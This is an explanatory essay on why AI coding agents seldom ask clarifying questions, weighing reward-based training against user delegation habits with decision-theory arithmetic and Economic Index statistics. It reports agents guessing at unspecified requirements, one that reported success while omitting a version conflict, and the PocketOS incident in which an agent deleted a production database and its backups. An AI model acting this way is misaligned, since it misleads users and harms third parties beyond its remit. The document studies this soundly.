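# User delegation habits as an explanation for AI agents that rarely check in

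## Why an agent might not check in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools (running code, editing files, sending messages) to carry out a task over many steps. People who work with agents, especially programmers, often find that an agent has finished a job by guessing at whatever the instructions left out, where a human colleague might have stopped to ask. One explanation is that models learned not to ask during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A competing explanation is that users increasingly hand over whole tasks, dislike interruptions and reward agents that just finish.

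*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of such a gap. A developer of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tells a coding agent: "Add Brotli decoding support." Brotli is a compression format, and supporting it requires version 1.25 or later of another package, urllib3, but Requests still accepts versions back to 1.21.1. The instruction sounds complete, but the developer hasn't said whether the agent should raise the minimum version, warn people whose version is too old, or let the library fall back on older formats. The developer also hasn't said whether to switch on Brotli alone or every format that urllib3 detects.

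The agent can ask the developer these questions and wait, or it can pick answers itself and carry on. The agent in the demonstration picked its own answers, changed a header, updated the documentation and reported success without mentioning the version problem. Fang and colleagues imagine someone with version 1.24 complaining three weeks later that the documented feature doesn't work. But every question takes up the developer's time, and not all of the five decisions that Fang and colleagues count in this small change are worth asking about.

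Whether an agent checks in depends partly on the model. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding models handle ambiguity, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, a much older model, sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking.

### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

A check-in is any point at which an agent stops to consult its user. Some check-ins are clarifying questions, which the model chooses to ask because the request leaves something unspecified. Others are permission prompts, in which the product, not the model, requests approval before an action such as deleting a file. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without permission prompts. Delegation means handing an agent a whole task and letting it decide how to do it. The asking rate is the share of tasks or turns in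 which the model asks a clarifying question. A turn is the agent's work between a user message and the agent's next stop.

An agent can still ask questions when its permission prompts are turned off. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, and according to Anthropic's developer documentation, these questions reach the user even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and coding product with confirmations switched off. The agents received 2,208 instructions, most of them deliberately vague, for routine operations work such as deleting stale branches or rolling back releases. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 44.5% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode did so in 1.7%.

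In everyday use, permission prompts and clarifying questions tend to disappear together. Claude Code's auto mode, in which interactive sessions now normally start, replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews each action. According to Anthropic's guide to the modes, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who only wanted to stop approving shell commands may therefore get fewer questions too.

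### How training could discourage questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule determines which attempts become more likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the common version for tasks that a program can grade. The model produces a group of solutions, a verifier scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training then makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely. For a coding agent, the verifier is often a set of tests.

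If an attempt ends in a question, nobody is there to answer it, so the code stays unwritten, the tests fail, and the attempt scores 0. An attempt that guesses scores 1 if the guess is right. If the chance of that is *p*, guessing scores *p* on average, so it scores higher than asking even when the guess is unlikely to be right, as long as *p* is above zero.

Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one vague request, guessing in six and asking a question in two. If three of the guesses pass and the other five attempts fail, the group average is 3/8, or 0.375. Each passing guess then counts as +0.625, and each failed guess or question as −0.375. Guesses average +0.125 and questions −0.375, so over many such updates questions would become rare. If a simulated user answers the questions, and attempts that ask then pass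 with probability *q*, asking scores higher on average than guessing whenever *q* is greater than *p*, the probability that a guess passes.

The training tasks may add to the effect. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that the prompts in existing datasets are deliberately precise and self-contained. Asking a question would seldom have helped with such prompts, even if someone had been there to answer, and the model may still not ask when real users give it vaguer requests.

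Sun and colleagues also ran a partial test, giving an open model of 36 billion parameters vague software tasks, a tool for asking questions and a simulated user to answer them. Training on task success alone raised its score for finding the code to edit from 38.59 to 56.77, while its interaction score fell slightly, from 43.70 to 42.45. The interaction score measures how many sessions required little effort from the user, not how often the model asked questions. Adding rewards for asking easily answered questions and respecting the user's preferences raised it to 75.55. This is weaker evidence than the training explanation needs, because it shows that rewarding task success failed to teach good questions but leaves open whether such a reward can remove an existing habit of asking. Ji and colleagues likewise argue that "completion-style reward" selects for acting, but they only tested models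 that were already trained.

Training can also make agents check in more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) was trained to judge when clarification is worthwhile, and it asks on 85.6% of vague instructions in one benchmark. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Whether training explains why an agent rarely checks in therefore depends on the particular rewards used, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

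### Three ways in which users could be the cause

According to the user-demand explanation, agents rarely check in because of what users request, tolerate and reward. This explanation is broad enough to cover three claims with quite different consequences.

The mildest explanation is that the model may behave exactly as before while people give it different work. Suppose an agent asks questions on 40% of vague tasks and 5% of well-specified ones. If the share of vague tasks falls from a half to a fifth, its asking rate drops from 22.5% to 12% without any change in the model. This explains silent agents only if the new requests prompt fewer questions, and delegation does not guarantee that. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A move towards more complex work would then raise the asking rate, unless people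 also give more detailed instructions.

A second possibility is that the model still has the tendency to ask but infers from its instructions or the setting that it shouldn't. In August 2025, OpenAI published a cheat sheet for coding with GPT-5 that includes sample text telling the model not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions. The standard prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the line "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". For automated pipelines, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* provides a reminder that the user isn't watching and cannot answer questions mid-task. If this account is right, removing such instructions should make the model start asking again.

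It is less clear that these lines express what users want, because developers write them based on an assumption about users. OpenAI tuned its Codex prompt against internal tests whose criteria included a bias for action. It recommends a "non-interactive" mode to people running such tests, but concedes that in actual use "more clarification may be desirable". Some of the pressure against asking may therefore come from test scores, even if it looks like user demand.

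The third claim is that users approve of and pay for agents that finish, and leave the ones that keep stopping, so developers train and ship agents that rarely stop. For permission prompts, the commercial reasoning is public. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* said that frequent approvals kept users from starting a large task and walking away. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cited "users' desire not to be interrupted" and reported that business customers who had adopted the mode shipped about 25% more proposed code changes. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the same pressure also affects the model's own questions, through ratings or sales that feed back into training.

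The explanations based on reinforcement learning and user demand overlap here. If customers' preferences decide what developers reward, user demand shapes agents' behavior through reinforcement learning. The dispute is then over whether agents came to ask fewer questions as an accidental result of how they were graded, or because developers chose that behavior to sell their product.

One recent model doesn't fit neatly with the idea that user demand selects for agents that rarely check in. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, because OpenAI designed it to be a better collaborator. The same guide also offers developers ready-made text to "bias towards action", for cases where the model stops and the user expected it to persist. This suggests that users do want uninterrupted work, but OpenAI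 probably wasn't responding to that demand alone when it built a model that asks more.

### Better guesses, and products that leave no room to ask

An agent may also ask less because it has less need to. A model can often infer what the user meant from the surrounding code, the documentation and the earlier conversation. If agents ask less for this reason, the decline would be good news. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome.

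Fang and colleagues' results lend this some support. On a benchmark of underspecified programming tasks, GPT-5.5 using its own judgement asked only 15.12% of the key questions, yet 62.50% of its programs passed the tests. Their method raised the share of key questions asked to 36.72%, but the pass rate only to 64.63%. Most of the questions it skipped seem to have mattered little, at least for passing those tests. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found a much larger loss with a weaker model, whose success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% when details such as error messages were removed from 700 software problem reports.

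Whether an agent can do without checking in depends largely on where the missing information is. When Ji and colleagues made the target of an instruction ambiguous ("the old one", when there were several candidates), agents that went ahead acted on a wrong target in 75.1% of cases, compared with 9.6% when the instruction named the target. The models tested were not the strongest available, but even a stronger model can't recover a fact that only the user knows. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that, given a vague request, Claude will often fall back on industry best practice that may not fit the task. An agent's silence also doesn't show that it has confidently inferred what the user wants, because it may not have noticed that anything was missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggle to tell underspecified instructions from complete ones.

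Products can also keep an agent from asking, sometimes unintentionally. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, intended for agents running with no person present, blocks the model's calls to its question tool. Ji and colleagues found that one model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex product but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or a dry run. They suspect that Codex offers an explicit way to ask and OpenCode doesn't, but they did not test this.

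### Why the cause matters for human oversight

Clarifying questions help people control what an agent does, and the way to restore them depends on why they are missing. If training removed the habit, developers have to change the reward. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded a small model (8 billion parameters) for asking relevant questions that users could answer, and it matched GPT-5's success rate with 41% fewer questions. If an instruction suppresses questions, developers can edit it instead of retraining the model. Anthropic suggests telling the model to pause for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. If the product gives the agent no way to ask questions, developers need to add one. If the agent asks less only because the mix of requests has changed, the model doesn't need fixing. If it asks less because its guesses have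 improved, counting wrong guesses is more useful than counting questions.

Selection by users is the hardest cause to undo, because a developer who retrains its agent to ask questions may lose customers to one who does not. A rule for all developers could in principle remove that disadvantage, but a crude one would do harm. Anthropic argues that requiring a human to approve every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety.

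An agent may need to check in even when its user would rather not be asked. In the 2026 PocketOS incident, according to Ji and colleagues, an agent reportedly working on a task in a test environment deleted the company's production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them. Those businesses had no say in how often the agent checked with its user. In Ji and colleagues' own tests, agents acted about as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

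Giving users what they want on permission prompts may do little harm. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the independent programmer Simon Willison also accepts that making people click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, though he notes that auto mode let 11% through. A reviewing model can detect a dangerous command but can't determine what a user prefers, such as whether the developer of Requests wanted to drop support for old versions of urllib3. Users do seem to engage when an agent shows them a choice of that kind. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

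## When asking is worth its cost, and how to separate user demand from training

An agent that never asks questions may have been trained out of asking, or it may be right not to ask because its user is away. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know roughly when a question is worth asking.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong (in the arithmetic of training rewards, *p* is the chance that it is right). Let *L* be the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the loss from asking, including any wait for the answer. The average loss is *pL* from guessing and *c* from asking, so the agent should ask when *pL* > *c*.

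In 1999 Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, made this kind of comparison for an office assistant called LookOut. The program ran on top of Microsoft Outlook and estimated, from the text of each email its user opened, the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave a utility, meaning a number for how good the outcome is, to each pairing of an action with what the user really wanted. If G stands for the user wanting an appointment, E for the evidence in the email and A for acting, the expected utility of acting is

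p(G|E) · u(A,G) + [1 − p(G|E)] · u(A,¬G).

Similar sums give the value of asking and of doing nothing, and LookOut takes the option with the highest value. Each option's value is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

The simpler rule follows if a correct action has a utility of 0, a wrong one −*L*, and a question −*c* whatever the user replies. If the agent's chance of error is *p*, acting has an expected utility of −*pL* and asking has −*c*, so the agent should ask when *p* exceeds *c*/*L*. If a mistake is twenty times as bad as a question, that threshold is 5%.

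LookOut's users were sitting at their screens, so a question mainly took their attention. Horvitz let them set the two thresholds. If a user was too busy to reply, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

The comparison applies the value of information, an idea that *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). The value of a piece of information is how much better one expects to do by deciding after learning it than by deciding now. In the paper's method, a language-model agent estimates this gain for each question it might ask, and asks only if the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The method was tested on a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14. The best agent that asked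 until its confidence passed a fixed level, regardless of how many points a mistake would lose, scored 11.49.

The value of an answer is *pL* only if the answer removes all doubt. *CATWAY* (2026), on robots that receive ambiguous instructions, gives the general condition that the answer must reduce the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. If a chance *p′* of error remains after the answer, the agent should ask only when (*p* − *p′*)*L* > *c*.

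*L* may also be smaller than it looks, because users can correct an agent after it has acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that asking first often brings no benefit when corrections take little effort. The paper's agent compares the value of asking with the value of acting now. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for an agent fine-tuned to clarify. It did so with about a fifth as many questions, so a low asking rate can be a sign of good judgement.

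Human colleagues are not a perfect standard for when to ask, either. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to respond in various ways to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Across such scenarios, a little uncertainty (two cabinets instead of one) raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty (a third cabinet) did not raise it further. Making mistakes more serious added only about 4.5 points, even though the serious mistakes included breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People seem to ask mostly because they are unsure, and only a little because of what is at stake.

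### When the user walks away

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess would take the user 20 minutes to repair. Guessing loses the user 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. If the user is at the keyboard and needs a minute to read and answer the question, *c* is 1, so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the user left just before the question came up and will be gone for 40 minutes. The user has other things to do, so a minute of delay matters less than a minute of work. If it counts as a quarter of a minute of work, the wait adds 10 minutes to the 1 minute for answering, so *c* is 11 and the agent should guess. The same model should therefore handle the same ambiguity differently because the user is away. With these numbers, it should guess instead of asking once the absence exceeds 20 minutes.

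If the agent had asked its question before the user left, asking would again have taken 1 minute. An agent whose users often walk away can therefore still ask questions, but it should look for gaps in the request as soon as it arrives and ask about them all together.

Claude Code ran into this problem in mid-2026. Thariq, the engineer who built its question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that as models improved and people used them differently, many users complained that questions were blocking long-running jobs. Thariq then changed Claude Code to carry on when nobody answered. Users objected, partly because Anthropic hadn't listed the change in its release notes, and the company made it optional. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), Claude Code now waits indefinitely by default, and users can set a timeout of 60 seconds, five minutes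 or ten minutes. When the time runs out, Claude Code uses the option the user had selected, if any, rather than the one it had recommended.

One user in that discussion had left Claude to do a job meant to take hours, and came back to find that it had asked a question and then stopped. The question came early in the task but after the user had gone, so the job waited until the user returned. Others valued the pause. Thariq had not designed the tool as a safety gate but conceded that it had become one for some users.

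Early answers also help more, because the agent has less work to redo. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at fixed points during the task. In one set of short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time when the missing information arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% when it never arrived. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer. The samples were small, and the timing of goal information made no clear difference on a set of simulated office tasks, where agents mostly failed even with full instructions.

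Some questions can't be asked before the work starts. The agent adding Brotli support to Requests could find the version conflict only by checking which versions of urllib3 the library accepts. That check takes a few seconds, but other conflicts surface only after an hour of work, when the user may be in a meeting. Instead of guessing or stopping, an agent can then leave the question in writing and continue with the parts that don't depend on the answer, so that waiting delays less of the work. It can also choose an action that is acceptable on either reading of the request, which lowers *L*.

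Delegation can also favour asking, because a wrong guess can do more damage in a larger task. If the error in the example wasted 60 minutes instead of 20, the expected loss would be 18 minutes, and the agent should stop and ask even though the user is away for 40. So more delegation doesn't by itself imply that agents should ask less. That depends on whether users' absences or the time lost to mistakes grows faster.

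Users may still push agents to ask less often than the rule recommends. They incur *c* as soon as the agent asks, and they notice it every time. The harm from a wrong guess often appears later and can fall on someone else, as it did on the car-rental businesses in the PocketOS incident.

### Splitting the asking rate by type of request

A model's overall asking rate is the average of its asking rates for each type of request, weighted by each type's share of all requests. We can therefore calculate how far a change in the mix of requests can lower the overall rate of an unchanged model.

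Anthropic labels a conversation directive if the user gives a task and the model completes it with minimal back-and-forth. Call the others iterative. Suppose that the model asks a question in 20% of iterative conversations and 5% of directive ones. Both rates are invented, but the shares that follow are ones Anthropic has measured on its chat product. With 27% of conversations directive, the overall asking rate is

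0.27 × 5% + 0.73 × 20% = 15.95%.

If the directive share rises to 39%, the overall asking rate falls to 14.15%. If the share then drops to 32%, the rate rises to 15.2%. The large shift towards delegation changes the asking rate by less than two percentage points, even though the model is assumed to ask four times as often in iterative conversations.

Suppose the observed rate had fallen from 15.95% to 8% while the directive share rose from 27% to 39%. The change in mix would account for 1.8 points of the 7.95-point drop, or 23%. The rest would have to come from the model asking less within each type.

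Demographers have long used this method to compare death rates, since a country can have a high death rate just because its people are old. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) credits Kitagawa, who in 1955 divided the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the rates at each age and a part due to the age structure. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) calls these parts the "rate effect" and the "composition effect".

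The split depends somewhat on which rates are held constant. The 1.8 points were calculated with the old rates of 20% and 5%. If both rates fell by the same proportion, to about 11.3% and 2.8%, the overall rate would be the observed 8%, and the shift in mix would account for only about 1 point at those new rates. Kitagawa's method uses the average of the old and new rates, which gives 1.4 points, or 18% of the fall. With these invented figures, the mix explains less than a quarter of the fall whichever rates are used.

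Unlike age in the death-rate calculation, whether a real conversation counts as directive depends partly on the model. A clarifying question adds back-and-forth, so it can turn a directive conversation into an iterative one. If training made a model ask less, the directive share would rise even if users sent the same requests, and the calculation would wrongly count that rise as a change in user behavior. Sorting conversations by the opening request alone would avoid this.

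The rate effect includes everything that makes a model ask less on requests of the same type, such as a developer's instruction not to ask, better guesses by the model, or users who are away more often. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training. The decomposition can put an upper limit on how much a changing mix of requests explains, but it can't divide the remainder among these causes.

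### Why usage records alone cannot settle the question

Economists face a similar difficulty, which they call an identification problem, when they study markets. Suppose the price of wheat and the amount sold both change over ten years. Each year's figures show where supply and demand met. If both have shifted, economists can't work out from prices and quantities alone how buyers or farmers respond to a change in price, however many years of data they collect. They need to find something that shifts one side and not the other. If incomes rise, for example, buyers want more wheat at any given price while the cost of growing it stays the same, so economists can use the new prices and quantities to see how farmers respond. They can use a bad harvest to see how buyers respond, because it reduces supply without changing demand.

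A record of how often agents ask has the same problem, because each month's figure depends on both the model and how people use it. The two tend to change together, because when a new model does better work, people give it bigger tasks and watch it less closely.

Suppose that last year's model asked in 16% of last year's tasks, and this year's model asks in 8% of this year's tasks (again, invented figures). To explain the fall, we also need to know how often last year's model would ask on this year's tasks, which the usage record doesn't show. If it would ask in 14% of them, the change in users accounts for 2 percentage points of the fall and the change in models for 6. If it would ask in 9%, users account for 7 points and models for 1.

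Two kinds of test can supply what is missing.

**A researcher can separate user demand from training by holding the model fixed and varying the user.** One way is to give one version of a model the same task many times, telling it in half the runs that the user is at the keyboard and in the other half that the user will be away for an hour. Everything else has to stay the same, including the product's own instructions. Comparing Claude Code with and without auto mode wouldn't isolate the effect of the user's absence, because auto mode also discourages the model from asking. A rougher method is to track a model that stays on the market for months. Its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same over that period, so a change in how often it asks must come from users, instructions or the product.

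One way to separate user demand from training is to give different models the same requests. Gulati and colleagues did this with seven office tasks that lacked some necessary detail. Three models ran 100 sessions each with a tool for asking questions and a simulated user who supplied the missing detail. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Differences between users can't explain that gap, because every model faced the same simulated user. But the models differ in nearly everything about how their developers built them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It would be more informative to compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, or two training runs that differ only in whether anyone answers the model's questions.

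Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it responds, also has to stay constant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as the effort increased. A product that raises the default effort could therefore lower the asking rate without new training or a change in users.

Neither test, even done perfectly, can show why a developer chose its training rewards. If the developer chose them because customers complained, the second test will still identify the model as the cause.

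### Predictions that differ

The user-demand explanation is mostly a claim about *c*, the burden a question places on the user in the decision rule. It holds that questions have become more burdensome for people who hand over a task and leave, and that agents, or the companies that build them, have responded. Agents should then ask less when a question would be a heavy burden and keep asking when it would be a light one. If reinforcement learning removed questions as a side effect, this burden should have much less effect on how often agents ask, because the training score never included the user's time.

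User demand and an accidental effect of training differ most clearly in how they should affect the timing of questions. A user who plans to leave loses a minute to a question at the start and perhaps an hour's progress to the same question later, so user demand should push questions towards the start of a task. An accidental effect of training should make questions rarer at every stage, including the start, because an unanswered question scores 0 whether it comes at the first step or the fortieth.

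| Observation | If users are the cause | If training removed questions by accident |
|---|---|---|
| When the remaining questions come | Mostly at the start, before the user leaves | No shift to the start; fewer throughout |
| The agent learns that the user is present | Asking recovers | Asking stays low |
| A wrong guess becomes more costly | Asking rises | Little change |
| The same model, as users delegate more | Asking falls gradually | No change |
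| A new model receives the same requests | Little change | Asking drops at the release |

For the second row, the researcher should mention only that the user is present. Explicitly telling the model to ask questions is a weaker test, because a model that has lost the habit of asking may still do so when instructed.

The last two rows don't separate the explanations if customers' preferences reach the model through training, because a developer who trains for those preferences will also produce a drop in questions at a release. The timing of questions can still help in that case. Customers who dislike interruptions have less reason to object to a question asked before work starts, so a developer trying to please them would have reason to keep such questions.

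Early questions wouldn't prove that users were responsible, however, because developers may want them for other reasons. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, required agents to agree on the scope of a task with the user, including when to pause for clarification, while avoiding unnecessary interactions. In its example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly prefers that Claude raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it midway, because half-finished actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. Training on either principle could move questions to the start without any change in what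 users want. Early questions would therefore be strong evidence that agents hadn't lost the habit of asking by accident, but only weak evidence that user demand was responsible.

If a model asks less because it has become better at guessing, it should stop asking questions it can answer from context, wherever they occur in the task, but still ask about facts that only the user knows. Better guessing alone would not explain why a model stops asking about those facts too.

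The evidence so far is thin, and some of it fits neither explanation well. In Gulati and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Neither model had learned to ask at the start, which is some evidence that user demand had not already shaped when they ask. But the simulated user was always available, so asking late never meant waiting for an answer, and neither model is current. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often on shared or production systems as on contained ones. This goes against the third prediction of the user-demand explanation, unless the agents failed to notice the higher stakes.

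User demand explains gradual change somewhat better than training does. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and that the increase was smooth across model releases. If new models were the main cause, we would expect jumps at the releases. Still, stretches can get longer because people assign bigger jobs, even if the agent is just as willing to ask.

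## Chat and API records of how often people hand over whole tasks

If users are the reason agents rarely check in, people should be handing over more whole tasks than they used to. Since early 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has tracked how often users give Claude a task and get it back with little discussion. It doesn't track how often Claude asks a question. The share of tasks handed over this way rose sharply in the first eight months of 2025, then fell by more than half of that increase.

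### How the Economic Index sorts conversations

The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and another million records from the company's API, which developers' programs use to send requests to Claude. Both samples came from a single week in November 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model does the reading and assigns each conversation to one of five types.

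Two of the five types count as automation. In directive conversations, the user hands over the task with minimal back-and-forth; Anthropic's example is "translate this document." In feedback loops, the user also hands over the task but gives Claude feedback along the way, as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, another of Anthropic's examples. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user works through a task together with Claude (task iteration), asks for comments on the user's own work (validation), or asks for information and explanations (learning). About 3% of conversations fit none of the five.

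A directive conversation can leave the model little to decide. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly directive but requires little decision-making from Claude. They therefore rate Claude's autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. Clarifying questions arise from decisions that a request leaves open, so if people sent Claude twice as many paragraphs to translate, the share of directive conversations would rise but Claude would have hardly anything more to ask about.

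### A rise in 2025 and a partial reversal

| Claude.ai sample | Directive | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | about 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | about 32% (estimate) | 44% | 53% |

The February 2026 directive share is an estimate from figures in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March 2026 report. It lists directive shares of 38.1% for people who had joined within the past six months and 29.4% for everyone else. Automation, which also includes feedback loops, was 49.8% for the newer users and 41.5% for the rest. The overall automation share was 44%, about three tenths of the way from the lower figure to the higher. Applying the same proportion to the directive shares gives about 32%, so delegation in chat had barely changed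 since November.

The rise to 39% attracted attention because automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August 2025. In an earlier edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) checked whether people were bringing different kinds of work. They found the shift towards directive use across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks doesn't explain it.

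Part of this rise comes from a change in the model used to label the conversations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the March sample, and the newer Sonnet 4 labelled the August one. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. The March report had found no change in the balance of automation and augmentation, according to Anthropic's summary as reposted in pixelsham's *Anthropic Economic Index*. If automation was still at about 41% in March, it rose by about four points on a consistent measure, half the rise shown in the table. Directive use still increased significantly when Sonnet 3.7 did the labelling.

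The labeller changed again for November, to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues describe the effects of such changes as modest, but another four-point effect would be as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November, so it is hard to be sure how much of the reversal came from changes in users' behaviour.

Subtracting the directive share from all automation in the table gives the share of feedback loops, conversations in which people hand over a task and then correct the result. That share fell from 14% of conversations in January 2025 to 10% in August, then returned to 13% in November. Directive use gained twelve points by August, and about four of those match the fall in feedback loops. This part of the rise seems to reflect less correcting rather than more delegating, since people in feedback loops had already handed over the task.

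Appel and colleagues suggested in 2025 that better models produce good work at the first attempt, so users need fewer follow-ups to correct it. Their coding figures fit this explanation. Tasks that create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations in eight months, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. But they also suggested that people were learning through practice to trust Claude with complete tasks, which would be a change of habit, and that the people using Claude might have changed.

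The January 2026 edition suggests that new features explain the reversal. Between August and November, Claude.ai added file creation, memory that carries over between conversations, and "Skills" for customising workflows. These may have encouraged people to stay and work on a result with Claude. If so, the habit of handing over tasks was not very strong, because a few product changes reversed seven points of the twelve-point rise in three months.

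Appel and colleagues still think the underlying trend is towards automation, because the November figure was higher than January's. That is reasonable, but it rests on a five-point difference in directive use, measured by different models. In the earlier worked example, even the full rise to 39% lowered the asking rate by less than two percentage points.

### Newcomers delegate more than long-standing users

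If people learn to delegate as they gain experience, those who have used Claude longest should delegate the most. Anthropic (2026) tested this in its March report, *Learning curves*, by comparing people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The experienced users were less directive, meaning they delegated whole tasks less often.

| Share of Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | Under six months | Six months or more |
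|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |

This 8.7-point gap is larger than the change in the overall directive share between August and November. According to Anthropic, the results are similar however one defines an experienced user. They also contradict the company's guess from the year before that automated use would be more typical of experienced and sophisticated users. In the 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. People in countries where fewer people use Claude were more likely to delegate complete tasks rather than work with it collaboratively, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks they brought.

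The comparison counts against the claim that experience makes people hand over more, but it doesn't refute it, because it compares different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. If early adopters had started in 2024 with a directive share of 20% and reached 29.4% by February 2026, while newcomers arrived at 38.1%, every early adopter could have become more willing to delegate and the experienced group would still be less directive. Anthropic accepts that early adopters may be a different sort of person, often a more technical one.

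The two groups also bring different work. Newer users' typical requests include writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while longer-standing users are more likely to want help with AI research, revising a manuscript or raising money for a startup. Requests like haikus seldom need several rounds of revision, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the gap in directive use. Anthropic compared the groups within narrowly defined tasks, but for success rates rather than directive use. Experienced users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher overall and about 3 points higher within the same task. If the gap in directive use shrank by a similar proportion, it would be around 5 points instead of 8.7, which would still be evidence against the idea that users delegate more as they gain experience.

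The experienced group excludes people who stopped using Claude within six months. If people who made a single request and disliked the answer were the most likely to leave, the remaining users would look collaborative even if nobody had changed how they used Claude. Experienced users may also have moved the work they delegate to Claude Code and kept the chat window mainly for tasks they want to discuss. Anthropic's figures show coding moving out of chat, but not whether experienced users moved more of it than others.

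An influx of new users can also change the overall figures. Sign-ups increased in early 2026, and the February sample coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. At the February rates, each ten-point increase in newcomers' share of conversations adds about 0.9 points to the directive share. Automation may therefore have fallen somewhat more among existing users than the slight overall drop that month suggests. But newcomers can't explain the whole twelve-point rise of 2025 unless the gap between the groups was wider then, because at the February rates even a switch from no newcomers to only newcomers would add just 8.7 points.

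Experienced users talk to Claude more than newer users do, but they let it decide about as much. Claude's average autonomy is 3.40 out of 5 for experienced users and 3.42 for newer ones. Between November and February, average autonomy on Claude.ai rose very slightly, from 3.38 to 3.41, while automation fell by a point. The directive share is therefore a poor guide to how many open decisions a model faces, and so to how many questions it would have reason to ask.

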